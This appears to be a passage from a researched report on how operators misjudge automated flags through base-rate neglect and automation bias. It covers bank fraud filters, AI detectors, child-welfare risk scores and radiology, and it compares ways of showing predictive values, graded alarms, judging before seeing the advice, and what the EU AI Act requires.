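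A teacher has no good way to find out which of those base rates applies to her class. An accused student will probably deny it whether or not he is guilty. If she wrongly gives him a failing grade, nothing afterwards shows her the mistake. Unlike the bank's clerk, she can act on flags for years without learning how often the software is right.

Universities can estimate the number of false accusations in advance. Vanderbilt University switched off a commercial AI detector in August 2023, partly because of how many papers it might falsely flag. The supplier claimed that the detector flagged only 1% of human-written papers. Students had submitted 75,000 papers the year before, so about 750 could have been flagged even if no student had cheated. The university could judge that number too high without knowing how many students used AI. The calculation doesn't show how reliable teachers thought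 the flags were.

The same base-rate problem arises when AI developers monitor their users. OpenAI has said that if its software detects that a teenager may be in danger of self-harm, a small trained team reviews the case before deciding whether to alert the parents. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That figure covers users of all ages and depends on OpenAI's detection method. At that base rate, flags as strong as those from the bank's filter would be right about 6% of the time. Reviewing every flag could easily be worthwhile given the stakes, but alerting parents about every flag would needlessly alarm about 15 families for each one that needed to know.

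### Can reviewers tell when a score is wrong?

Some of the best evidence on how workers respond to automated flags comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, software has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from county records. If a child's predicted risk of being removed from home is high enough, the software also shows a flag, and a worker who wants to drop the report needs a supervisor's approval.

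For more than a year, some database searches wrongly returned zeros, so workers often saw an incorrect score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova compared the scores workers saw with the correct ones for 10,946 reports. The two matched exactly for 22% of reports and were close for most of the others, but 10% of the scores were off by more than five points. The flag was missing from 1,958 of the 2,849 reports that should have had it.

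Workers investigated those 1,958 reports about as often as the ones on which the flag did appear. More generally, if two reports had the same correct score but one was displayed with a score that was too low, that one had about 1.7 times the odds of being investigated, so the workers weren't just following the displayed score.

The fault did not occur at random, and the reports with low scores appear to have been more serious in ways that the correct score didn't capture. Once investigators had looked into them, these reports had about 2.8 times the odds of leading to services for the family or the reopening of an earlier case. The workers seem to have noticed dangers that even the correct score would have understated, which makes the result more impressive. But the difference in seriousness also means we can't tell how they would have treated two equally dangerous reports that differed only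 in the displayed score.

The workers did less well when a flag appeared by mistake. Reports with a mistaken flag had about 2.4 times the odds of being investigated, and those investigations less often led to services or a reopened case. Fogliato and colleagues consider this a hint of automation bias. But there were only 41 such reports, and the increase in investigations was not statistically significant at the researchers' threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.02).

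It's also unclear whether the workers believed the false flags. They had to persuade a supervisor only when they disagreed with a flag. A worker might have ordered an investigation into a report she thought was harmless, either to save time or to avoid blame if she turned out to be wrong.

The study doesn't test base-rate neglect, which would have been less dangerous here than in the other examples because real cases were far from rare. After the software arrived, 17% of the investigated reports led to services and 16% were connected to an existing case. A worker who gave the base rate too little weight would have made a much smaller mistake than somebody who did the same when reviewing security alerts.

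Still, the workers had advantages that the reviewers of other flags often lacked. They knew what the caller had said, and they could see correct information in the county's records that the software had missed. Many had also done the job before the software existed, so they knew how to judge a report without a score. Fogliato and colleagues can't tell which of these advantages mattered most, because they studied only one county, where all of them were present. They also leave open whether workers hired after the software arrived would be as good at noticing its mistakes.

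## Does it help to show the operator the base rate or the predictive value?

Operators can learn from experience that most of a system's flags are false, but this can take hundreds of flags. A bank could spare its clerks this learning period by printing a figure beside each flag. Several figures would be true and relevant, but some would require much more arithmetic from the clerk than others.

### Four figures for the same flag

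| What the bank displays | Wording for the usual stream of payments | What the clerk still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate alone | "10 in every 10,000 payments are fraudulent" | How much the flag raises that chance, which she can't do without knowing how good the filter is |
| Hit rate and false-alarm rate | "The filter flags 90% of frauds and 2% of harmless payments" | The base rate, and then the whole of Bayes' rule |
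| Predictive value | "9 of every 209 flagged payments are fraudulent (4.3%)" | Nothing, unless she has other evidence about this payment |
| Recent count | "Of the last 209 flags, 9 were frauds and 200 were false alarms" | How much of the result is luck, and whether anything has changed since |

Showing the base rate alone probably wouldn't help much. Everyone who answered the cab problem was given the base rate, and the typical answer was still 80%. A clerk who did take the base rate seriously could make the opposite mistake. If she doesn't know how good the filter is, she may decide that a flagged payment has only a 0.1% chance of being fraudulent, and close it.

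The hit rate and false-alarm rate are risky to show by themselves, because the 90% hit rate is the biggest number on the screen and looks like the probability that the flag is correct. Adding the base rate gives the clerk all the information she needs, but she then has to calculate 0.001 × 0.90 ÷ (0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.02). *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis in which an average of 4% of people solved such problems correctly when the numbers were given as probabilities.

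### Counts from one population

In 1995, the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage showed that many more people get the right answer if the same information comes as natural frequencies, which are counts from one imagined population. For the bank, the text would read: "Of 10,000 payments, 10 are fraudulent. The filter flags 9 of those 10. It also flags 200 of the 9,990 harmless payments." The clerk only has to add 9 and 200 to see that 9 of the 209 flagged payments are frauds. She doesn't have to multiply by the base rate, because the counts already include it.

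*Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* puts a version of the breast-screening problem in this form, so the reader can see that 80 of the 1,030 women who test positive have cancer.

Writing each rate as a count isn't enough. Suppose the bank's screen reads: "1 in 1,000 payments is fraudulent. The filter flags 900 in 1,000 frauds and 20 in 1,000 harmless payments." These numbers look like natural frequencies, but each "1,000" is a different group. The 900 come from a thousand frauds, which the bank would see only among a million payments, and the 20 come from a thousand harmless payments, which it sees in any batch of about that size. A clerk who treats them as one population will compare 900 true flags with 20 false ones and conclude that a flag is 98% likely to be right. That is exactly the answer she would get by ignoring the base rate. (The 2022 experiment on computer-aided detection used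 a partial frequency format of this kind, and it didn't prevent the radiologists' errors.)

The full natural-frequency format has helped people in many groups. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, 7% of medical students gave the right answer with probabilities and 45% did with natural frequencies. In *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, the share rose from 20% to 39%. *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests* reports that almost nobody could interpret the test results from percentages, while almost 30% could from natural frequencies. The same people rated the two formats as about equally useful, so a bank might learn little about which display its clerks understand by asking which one they find more helpful.

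### Why most people still get it wrong

The meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs that Weber and colleagues cite found an average success rate of 24% with natural frequencies, so about three in four people still fail. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (2016), their conference summary of that work, covers 90 effects from 30 papers. The advantage of natural frequencies was smaller when both formats came with a picture, and when both used a "short menu", which gives the reader the share of cases that are both real and flagged, and the share that are flagged at all. This makes sense, since a short menu leaves the reader little to calculate in either format.

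Weber and colleagues found that many of the people who failed had translated the counts back into probabilities and then gone wrong in the harder calculation. The researchers suggest that this is the Einstellung effect, in which people stick to a method they have practised even when an easier one is available. In the original 1942 demonstration, people learned a complicated way of measuring out water with three jars and kept using it on problems with a much simpler solution. German pupils spend years calculating with probabilities at school and may not think that counting is proper mathematics.

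Weak numeracy is another reason. In a questionnaire study of 342 college students, Gretchen Chapman and Jingjing Liu found that natural frequencies mainly helped students who were already good with numbers. If clerks are similar, the display would be least useful to those who struggle with numbers, even though they need the most help.

These success rates probably overstate the practical problem. Researchers usually count an answer as correct only if it is exactly right or close to it. A clerk who reads the counts and concludes that "maybe one flag in ten is a fraud" would be marked wrong, but she is much less likely to freeze an innocent customer's account than a clerk who believes that 90% of flags are frauds.

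Diagrams can help as well. A tree diagram splits the 10,000 payments into 10 frauds and 9,990 harmless payments, then splits each group into flagged and unflagged. *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* compared trees with plain text:

| | Text only | Tree only |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 6% correct | 22% correct |
| Natural frequencies | 42% correct | 60% correct |

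People who answered correctly were also faster with the frequency tree, taking a median of about 3 minutes, compared with about 10 minutes with the probability text.

Psychologists disagree about why the counts work. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, describe the two main accounts. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage think that human minds are adapted to counts, because people have always met events one at a time and have met percentages only recently. Their critics say that counts help only because they make it clear which groups lie inside others, such as the 9 frauds among the 209 flags. If the critics are right, a good diagram should also help people who are working with probabilities. The tree did help them, though less than putting counts in plain text. This smaller benefit doesn't refute the critics,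 because counts also spare the reader some multiplication.

An icon array also shows how the groups overlap, using one symbol for each case. The bank would need a grid of 100 by 100 dots, with the 10 fraudulent payments in red and a ring around each of the 209 flagged ones. Weber and colleagues list icon arrays among the pictures that have improved people's answers, though they also note one study in which pictures didn't help. Icon arrays are awkward for rare events because a small grid has too few dots to show them. Here, 100 dots would represent only a tenth of a fraudulent payment. The bank could instead draw only the 209 flagged payments, with the 9 fraudulent ones in red, which would fit on a small screen and show the clerk the predictive value directly.

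If the bank knows that the filter produces 9 true flags and 200 false ones, it can do the division for the clerk. Researchers have mostly studied natural frequencies as a way to help people reason with separate figures, but a bank has software that can combine them. The full set of counts is still useful in training, since it shows a sceptical clerk how a filter that catches 90% of frauds can be wrong about 96% of the payments it flags. According to Fenwick and colleagues, people can learn to solve such problems with either probabilities or natural frequencies, and can retain the skill. But on the screen, "9 of every 209 flagged payments are fraudulent" leaves less room for error than the full set of counts.

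### Friend or unknown?

Operators have to combine the numbers with what they see for themselves, often in a hurry, whereas people solving textbook problems just read the numbers and give an answer. Defence R&D Canada, a military research agency, sponsored some of the best-known experiments on this, and Bryant (2009) summarises them in *Combat Identification (15au)*.

The experiments simulated a device that helps soldiers avoid shooting their own side. A unit on the rifle sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If there is no reply, the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder isn't working, so the device can only report "unknown".

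The chance that an "unknown" target is an enemy depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose that half of 100 targets are enemies, the rest are friends, and one friend in five has a faulty transponder. The soldier gets no reply from 50 enemies and 10 friends, so an unknown target is 83% likely to be an enemy. If only 10 of the 100 targets are enemies, he gets no reply from 10 enemies and 18 friends, and the chance falls to 36%. A soldier who learned to shoot at unknown targets in the first situation would mostly shoot friends in the second, even though the device is equally good in both.

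Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested whether it helps to tell people how reliable the device is. As well as counting how often people went along with it, they compared each person's decision criterion with the ideal one, which they calculated from the share of enemies and the payoffs for each outcome. People found it hard to estimate the device's reliability, but when the researchers told them the true figure, their trust and reliance became more appropriate.

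In Bryant's study, people who believed the device was reliable tended to trust it, and people who trusted it tended to rely on it, but the direct link between belief and reliance was weak. So a clerk could believe the figure on her screen and still not change what she does.

How the figure appears may therefore matter. In a later experiment, published in full in 2011, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson compared ways of showing a device's reliability. One was a graphic that faded and broke up as the device became less reliable. They also varied whether the reliability was part of the identification signal or shown separately. The fading graphic made people better at telling enemies from friends, and building the reliability into the signal brought their reliance on the device closer to the ideal. For the bank, this suggests putting "9 in 209" inside the flag rather than in a corner of the screen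 or a training manual.

### Telling mine hunters the false-alarm rate

The reliability of an "unknown" reply is close to what the soldier needs to know. A false-alarm rate isn't, and telling people about it seems to do less good. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 people from a university to find mines in sonar images of the seabed. Half the images contained a mine. In some blocks of trials, software drew a box around anything it took for a mine. It had two settings, and at both it was right about 83% of the time:

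| Setting | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Predictive value if half the images contain a mine | Predictive value if 1% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 78% | 12% | 87% | 6.2% |
| High | 90% | 24% | 79% | 3.6% |

(The last two columns follow from the counts the researchers report.) A participant who knows only that the false-alarm rate is 24% can't tell whether a box is probably right or almost certainly wrong.

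Before each block with the software, the researchers told half the participants which setting it was on and what false-alarm rate to expect. These participants trusted the software more, but they were no better at finding mines. The software didn't help either group much. Participants were right 84% of the time in their second block without it, and 81% or 82% of the time with it.

Knowing the false-alarm rate did affect how readily people reported mines. Uninformed participants reported them more readily when the software was on its high setting, while informed participants hardly changed. Knocton and colleagues see this as a benefit because the software's setting didn't change how common mines were and the uninformed group may have been copying the software.

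The steadier criterion wasn't clearly better, though. On the scale used, zero means no leaning either way, and both groups scored above 1, so they were reluctant to report mines. Half the images contained a mine, so the ideal score is about zero if misses and false alarms are equally bad. The uninformed group moved slightly closer to that, from 1.12 to 1.01. The researchers also combined images with and without boxes when they calculated these scores. Someone using the software well should give a box less weight on the high setting, because more boxes are false, and should be more reassured by the absence of one, because the software misses fewer mines. These two changes could largely cancel out in the combined score.

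The wording of the instructions may also have confused people. Participants read that they should expect a false alarm on 24% or 12% of the trials, but those were the percentages for images without a mine. Half the images had a mine, so false alarms occurred on 12% or 6% of all trials. Researchers who study false alarms can mix up the two denominators, so a bank should probably not expect its clerks to distinguish them.

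Knocton and colleagues recommend testing displays of the predictive value instead. Du, Huang and Yang had made a similar comparison in *Not All Information Is Equal* (2020), using a simulated surveillance task with an imperfect threat detector. People who saw the detector's predictive values relied on it more appropriately and scored better than people who saw its hit rate and the share of harmless cases it did not flag. This is about the most direct evidence for showing the predictive value rather than the error rates.

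Telling operators about the system seems to work better than telling them about their own trust. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) reports that greater transparency helped people use automated advice, but feedback designed to align their trust with the system did not make their use of the advice more accurate.

### Do error rates make people wiser or just more lenient?

A figure can change people's decisions without improving their judgment, and it can be hard to tell whether their judgment has improved. An experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025 illustrates this difficulty. Laypeople acted as mock jurors in two cases, with 652 participants in one and 682 in the other. In each case, a patient was suing a radiologist who had missed an abnormality, such as bleeding in the brain, and the participants decided whether the radiologist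 was liable.

One group read about a radiologist who worked without AI. A second group read that an AI system had also missed the abnormality, and a third read that the AI had found it. Two more groups read the same AI stories with an error rate added. When the AI had found the abnormality, the added rate was a false discovery rate of 50%, meaning that half of its flags are wrong. When the AI had missed it, the added rate was a false omission rate of 1%, meaning that 1% of the patients it clears have the abnormality.

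Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* reports that in the brain-bleed case, 56% of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI, half when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. Telling participants either of the AI's error rates made them less likely to hold the radiologist liable. Giving the false omission rate, for example, reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third.

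Bernstein thinks that people tend to see AI as magic, and sympathize more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes. That fits the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, because overruling a flag is easier to excuse if half of them are wrong than if nearly all are right. Even so, a 50% chance of a brain bleed surely deserves a careful second look.

It doesn't fit the false omission rate so well. In that version, the radiologist agreed with the AI, and a 1% rate makes the AI look very good. A juror could still reason that a radiologist was entitled to feel reassured by a system whose all-clears are right 99% of the time. But whether that reassurance is justified depends on the base rate, which the juror may not have. If only 1% of the patients scanned are bleeding, an AI that never flagged anybody would also have a false omission rate of 1%, even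 though its all-clears would be useless.

The jurors may have weighed each number sensibly, or any official-looking statistic about errors may have made them more lenient. Bernstein's description of the effect, that the percentages made people "more radiologist friendly", fits both explanations. The experiment can't distinguish between them because both numbers gave jurors a reason to be lenient.

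Showing jurors an error rate that counts against the radiologist would reveal whether such figures improve their judgment or just make them more lenient. If the AI found the bleed and only 5% of its flags are wrong, jurors who understand the figure should be harsher on the radiologist who overruled it, while jurors who just respond to the mention of errors would still be more lenient. Researchers could also vary how careful the radiologist had been. If the figure improves judgment, the gap between verdicts on careful and careless radiologists should widen, whereas if it only makes jurors lenient, they should find against both less often.

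Likewise, a bank clerk who sees "9 in 209" and closes more flags has changed her criterion but hasn't become better at spotting fraud. The change helps if she used to freeze every flagged account, but it hurts if she used to open every flagged payment and a missed fraud costs 50 times as much as a needless check. The bank should therefore also show her the threshold for each action: "Open the file if the chance of fraud is above 2%. Freeze the account only if it is above 50%."

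### When the figure goes out of date

A predictive value is correct only for the base rate at which it was measured. If criminals obtain a batch of stolen card numbers and fraud becomes ten times as common, the clerk's screen will still show 4.3% when the true figure is 31%. The simple blocking rule described earlier would cut the true figure to 0.9%, but the screen would still show 4.3%, so a clerk with a 2% threshold would keep opening payments that she should let through. The hit rate and false-alarm rate would be less likely to change, which is the best argument for displaying them, but people find them the hardest figures to use.

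A running count of recent flags updates itself, but the bank has to decide how far back it should go. These are the figures for two lengths of record:

| Flags in the count | Range in which the displayed value will usually fall if nothing changes | Payments before the count is fully up to date after a tenfold rise in fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 209 | 1.9% to 7.2% | About 7,300 |
| 2,090 | 3.4% to 5.2% | About 73,000 |

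The short count reflects a change sooner, but it varies so much by chance that a clerk could easily mistake a random rise for a crime wave. The long count is steadier, but after a change it mixes old and new conditions for ten times as long.

A count also depends on someone finding out which flags were true. If the software records every flag that a clerk closes unread as a false alarm, the displayed value will fall. Clerks will then have more reason to close flags unread, and the value will fall further. The bank could prevent this by investigating a random sample of all flags and calculating the displayed value from that sample.

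Alternatively, the bank could estimate the current base rate from the number of flags, without investigating any of them, and have the software recalculate the predictive value:

base rate = (share of payments flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

In the usual stream the filter flags 2.09% of payments, so the estimated base rate is (0.0209 − 0.02) ÷ 0.88, or about 0.1%. If the filter starts to flag 2.88%, the estimate rises to 1%.

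This works only if the filter's error rates stay the same, and when fraud is rare, even a small change in them can badly distort the estimate. Suppose shopping habits change slightly before Christmas and the false-alarm rate rises from 2% to 2.1%, while fraud stays at 0.1%. The filter will flag about 2.19% of payments. The formula will put fraud at about 0.21%, roughly twice its real level, and the screen will display a predictive value of nearly 9% when the correct one is 4.1%. The bank would still have to investigate some flags to find out whether fraud or the false-alarm rate had risen.

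## Does it help to change when and how the flag appears?

When the bank shows a figure beside the flag, the clerk still receives the flagged payment and decides what to do with it. The bank could instead change her job by asking for her estimate before she sees the flag, sorting flags into strong and weak ones, requiring a second flag, or adding known frauds to her work for practice. Each change has a drawback, usually extra time or missed frauds.

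### Estimating before the flag appears

If the clerk has to say how likely fraud is before the machine gives its verdict, she has to think about the prior while nothing else is competing for her attention. Mikhaylova and colleagues build their prototype interface around this idea. It has three tabs:

1. The user reads the case, predicts the outcome, and says how likely that prediction is to be right, on a scale from 50% to 100%.
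2. The system shows the AI's prediction, together with its hit rate and false-alarm rate.
3. The system combines the user's estimate with the AI's prediction by Bayes' rule and shows the result. A slider lets the user change the prior and watch the answer move.

Suppose the clerk thinks a payment has a 0.1% chance of being fraudulent, and the filter then flags it. The third tab will show a 4.3% chance of fraud. If she drags the prior up to 20%, the result rises to 92%, so she can see how much the chance of fraud after a flag depends on her prior.

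Nobody seems to have tested this on users. The 2025 paper proposes developing and testing the prototype, and the abstract of the 2026 paper by Mikhaylova and colleagues presents it but doesn't mention a user test.

The design also has some problems with rare events if the scale moves in whole percentages. A clerk who says she is 99% sure that the payment is harmless will see a 31% chance of fraud, and one who says 100% will see zero. The correct answer lies between these two settings. The system also treats the user's estimate and the AI's prediction as if they rested on separate evidence. If the clerk and the filter have both reacted to the same strange foreign account, the system will count that account twice.

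A more basic difficulty is that the clerk sees only payments the filter has flagged. A radiologist reads every mammogram, so the software can easily show its result after she has given hers. To do the same, the bank would have to mix in unflagged payments and pay the clerk to read those too. Otherwise, the bank could enter the 0.1% itself with the same result.

### What happens when people judge first?

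Researchers have tested the simpler idea of making people commit to an answer before they see the machine's, including in the experiment by Agudo and colleagues on defendants and witness statements. Each person in that experiment judged three defendants, and the AI was right about two and wrong about the third.

| | Judged before seeing the AI's verdict | Judged after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Right about the defendant the AI got wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
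| Right about both defendants the AI got right | 35.1% | 63.2% |

The people in the first column hadn't yet seen any advice about the case, so the table shows how much the AI's verdict sways people, for better or worse, rather than a trade-off between resisting bad advice and using good advice. The final decision is what matters to the bank. After the first group saw the wrong verdict, the share with the right answer fell to 43.2%. In the other group, which had the verdict in front of them, 34.2% were right, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

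Only 25 of the 150 people adopted the wrong verdict, while 67 chose the middle option, a "medium" probability of guilt.

Agudo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Green and Chen that had a more encouraging result. People estimated the chance that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Those who gave an estimate before seeing the algorithm's, and another afterwards, were more accurate than those who saw the algorithm's estimate first or never saw it.

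In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked people whether two photographs showed the same person. An AI system judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly. In one experiment, 86 people worked under three conditions: with no advice, with the AI's verdict shown alongside the photographs, or with the verdict shown after they had decided, and only if it contradicted them. They did better with either kind of advice than with none. The table compares the two kinds, as shares of all decisions.

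| | Verdict shown at once | Decide first, verdict shown only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, although the AI was right | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Wrong, and so was the AI | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| Right | 92.3% | 93.2% |

The difference in overall accuracy wasn't statistically significant. When people decided first, they were somewhat more accurate if the AI was right and somewhat less accurate if it was wrong. The extra errors arose because the system gave no alert when the person and the AI made the same mistake, so nobody rechecked the decision.

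Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but also make people reject correct advice more often. In this experiment, though, people who made their own decision first saw the AI's verdict only when it differed from theirs, so a higher rejection rate was to be expected. The reported figures imply that they switched to the AI's answer about 59% of the time when it was right and about 16% of the time when it was wrong. That is fairly good judgment, although they still rejected many correct verdicts.

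In another of the experiments, 80 people could choose when to see the AI's verdict. They asked for it on about a quarter of the pairs and were no more accurate overall than when they always saw it.

Under-reliance is still a risk, since people tend to defend an answer once they have given it. An exploratory analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases in which 27 people's first answers differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale lowered the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%. The analysis controlled for whether the person and the AI were right, so the confident people weren't holding out just because they were correct more often. Doctors in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* also tended to stay close to the diagnoses they had made without help, and having to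 write those down first may have made this worse.

At the bank, that stubbornness would mostly lead clerks to miss frauds. A clerk who says "harmless" about every payment before seeing the flag will be right 99.9% of the time and could become very confident in that answer. These experiments don't show whether estimating first reduces base-rate neglect, because none of them varied how common the real cases were. In the face-matching experiments, half of the pairs matched.

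### Grading the alert by likelihood

An ordinary flag doesn't show whether a payment barely crossed the filter's cut-off or far exceeded it. In 1988 Robert Sorkin and colleagues proposed likelihood alarms, which use different colours or spoken messages to tell the operator how likely the event is.

The bank could divide its 209 flags into red and yellow ones:

| | Frauds | Harmless | Predictive value |
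|---|---|---|---|
| Red flags | 6 | 20 | 23% |
| Yellow flags | 3 | 180 | 1.6% |
| All flags | 9 | 200 | 4.3% |

A clerk who opens payments with more than a 2% chance of being fraudulent should open every flagged payment if all flags look alike, but only the red ones if she can tell red flags from yellow. Opening only the red ones reduces her needless checks from 200 to 20, but she misses three more frauds. If a missed fraud costs as much as 50 needless checks, the bank saves the cost of 30 checks, which is a small gain. If a missed fraud cost 100 times as much as a needless check, she should open the yellow ones as well.

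Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared graded and single alarms among people doing another task at the same time. With graded alarms, people trusted the system more, complied with its alarms more often, and did better at both tasks. Being able to check the alerts improved people's responses with both systems, but checking took time away from the other task only with single alarms. People apparently used the grades to decide which alerts were worth checking.

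Graded alarms don't always help. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, found that they had no benefit over a single alarm when checking was more demanding. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had people steer a simulated ship to avoid collisions, using advice from an automated system that was right about seven times in eight. Showing the system's confidence beside each recommendation didn't improve people's use of the advice or the safety of their manoeuvres.

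Kokje and colleagues also tried adding a similarity score for the two faces to the AI's verdict, but it didn't reduce errors, possibly because the score wasn't a probability. The AI called any pair above 60% a match, so a score of 65% meant only that the pair had narrowly passed, and people had no way to tell how often such pairs were real matches. Similarly, a clerk who sees a red flag can't tell how often such flags are frauds unless the bank says that about a quarter of them are.

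Even good labelling only shifts the cry-wolf effect to the yellow flags. Fewer than 2% of these are frauds, so the clerk will probably learn to ignore them. That would be sensible at the bank's usual base rate. But if fraud becomes ten times as common, about 14% of the yellow flags will be frauds, and she may still ignore them.

### Raising the cut-off

The bank could also stop showing yellow flags, which amounts to raising the filter's cut-off. The clerk would then get 26 flags instead of 209, but the filter would miss four in ten frauds instead of one in ten. If she would have ignored the yellow flags anyway, the bank loses nothing. However, she can no longer look at them on a quiet day.

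A higher cut-off can even reduce the number of real cases that the operator and machine together miss. In a later experiment by Manzey's group in Berlin, 60 students ran the simulated chemical plant, where 30% of the containers were now bad, with one of four alarm systems. They couldn't check the alarms. One system had a low cut-off, and 43% of its alarms were true. Another had a higher cut-off, and 69% of its alarms were true. The other two gave graded alarms with three or four levels. The machine with the higher cut-off missed more bad containers by itself, but the students who used it let the fewest through. Presumably they acted on most of its alarms, whereas students with the more sensitive machine ignored many true alarms along with the false ones.

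Students with the four-level system were also better at telling good containers from bad ones than those with the low cut-off, but only the higher cut-off seemed to reduce misses. A bank might therefore want to try a stricter filter before it designs a more elaborate display. The result may not carry over, though, because most alarms from the stricter machine were true, while even the bank's red flags are false three times in four.

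### Requiring a second flag

Suppose the bank sends the 209 flagged payments to a second filter that is just as good as the first and makes its errors independently. It will flag 90% of the 9 frauds, or about 8, and 2% of the 200 harmless payments, which is 4. About 67% of the payments with two flags will be frauds. In odds, each flag multiplies by 45:

1:999 × 45 × 45 = 2,025:999, or about 2:1

If the bank checks only the payments that both filters flag, it misses about one more fraud in every 10,000 payments, because both filters flag only 81% of frauds. But it also avoids 196 needless checks, which is worthwhile if a missed fraud costs 50 times as much as a check. The clerk could justify freezing an account after two flags if freezing an innocent customer's account were no worse than letting a fraud through.

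The calculation fails if the filters tend to make the same mistakes. For example, both may react to large payments abroad, and the harmless payments that the first filter flagged may mostly come from customers on holiday. The second filter will then wrongly flag far more than 2% of these payments, even if it flags only 2% of harmless payments overall.

| Share of the first filter's false flags that the second repeats | Harmless payments with two flags | Chance of fraud after two flags |
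|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 4 | 67% |
| 10% | 20 | 29% |
| 50% | 100 | 7.5% |

Even a small overlap in false flags greatly reduces the share of payments flagged by both filters that are frauds, because harmless payments far outnumber frauds. To detect the overlap, the bank has to run the second filter on payments the first has flagged and count how many of the false flags it repeats. The bank can't detect it from the supplier's figures, because the second filter's hit rate and false-alarm rate are the same in every row.

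A second test is more likely to be independent if it uses a different source of information. Phoning the customer to ask whether she made the payment would probably be better than buying another program to analyse the same records. The photo lineup in the Detroit case was a poor second test because it relied on the same video as the software.

A second opinion is also a weaker check if the person or machine giving it has seen the first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, an AI system gave its diagnosis either before or after seeing the doctor's. In a sample of 29 cases from each arm, the AI's answer included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them, and in 3% when it hadn't. A doctor who asks an AI system about her own diagnosis may therefore mistake a repetition of her view for an independent opinion. She could avoid this by giving the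 system the patient's details without her diagnosis.

### Feedback and planted frauds

Continued feedback helped the students in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment give an automated system's cues roughly the right weight. But what people learn from feedback depends on the cases they have recently seen. Kokje and colleagues cite a face-matching experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which people were told after each decision whether they had been right. Those who repeatedly saw the AI give correct advice came to rely on it more. The bank's clerk would correctly learn that most flags are false, but she would see only nine frauds in every 209 flags and get little practice at recognising one.

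Airports have a similar shortage of real threats, so they use software known as threat image projection to add pictures of guns, knives and bombs to X-ray images of real luggage. The software then tells the screener whether she spotted them. This gives her practice and immediate feedback, and the airport can measure how many threats she misses.

Planting targets also makes threats seem more common than they are, which is partly intended. People who rarely find a target become reluctant to report one (the low-prevalence effect described earlier), and planted targets counteract this. In laboratory luggage searches that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2007, people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback. This practice works by making people more willing to report a target, so it also leads to more false alarms.

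Suppose the bank adds 50 known frauds to the clerk's 209 flagged payments, and she finds that 59 of the 259 flags, or 23%, are frauds. If she treats a missed fraud and a needless action as equally bad, she should act only when the evidence in the file favours fraud by about 22 to 1. Going by her new experience, she will act at 3.4 to 1, so she will catch more of the real frauds but also act against more innocent customers.

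She would make the same change if she knew the true base rate and thought a missed fraud 6.6 times as bad as a needless action. The bank can therefore choose the number of planted frauds to match the costs of its errors. But it has to be sure she isn't already allowing for those costs, or the planted frauds will make her count them twice.

Planted frauds are safest when the next step is minor, such as opening a file or searching a bag. They are riskier if the clerk can freeze accounts on her own authority, because she learns to expect flags to be right about five times as often as they really are. Once she has decided, the bank should tell her which frauds were planted, and it should leave them out of any predictive value it displays.

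Planted frauds might be particularly useful among the payments that the filter passes. The mammogram readers described earlier missed many of the cancers that the AI had missed, and without planted frauds, a clerk who checks unflagged payments would almost never find one. But the false-alarm problem is also worse there, because with only one real fraud among 9,791 unflagged payments, even ten planted ones would make fraud seem about 11 times as common as it is.

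### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will soon require suppliers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output correctly and override it. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. The National Law Review (July 2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that an amendment in force since 27 July has postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and decisions about welfare benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, such as many medical devices. Neither date probably applies to the bank's filter, because the Act excludes systems for detecting financial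 fraud from its high-risk category for credit scoring.

There is some evidence that it helps to tell people the system can make errors. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), people chose job applicants with the help of an AI-based dashboard. Those who had been told about possible errors in the system checked its recommendations more thoroughly. Telling people that they were responsible for the decision had no such effect. People who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants, although that is only a correlation. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found in three experiments with a medical setting that warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's biases.

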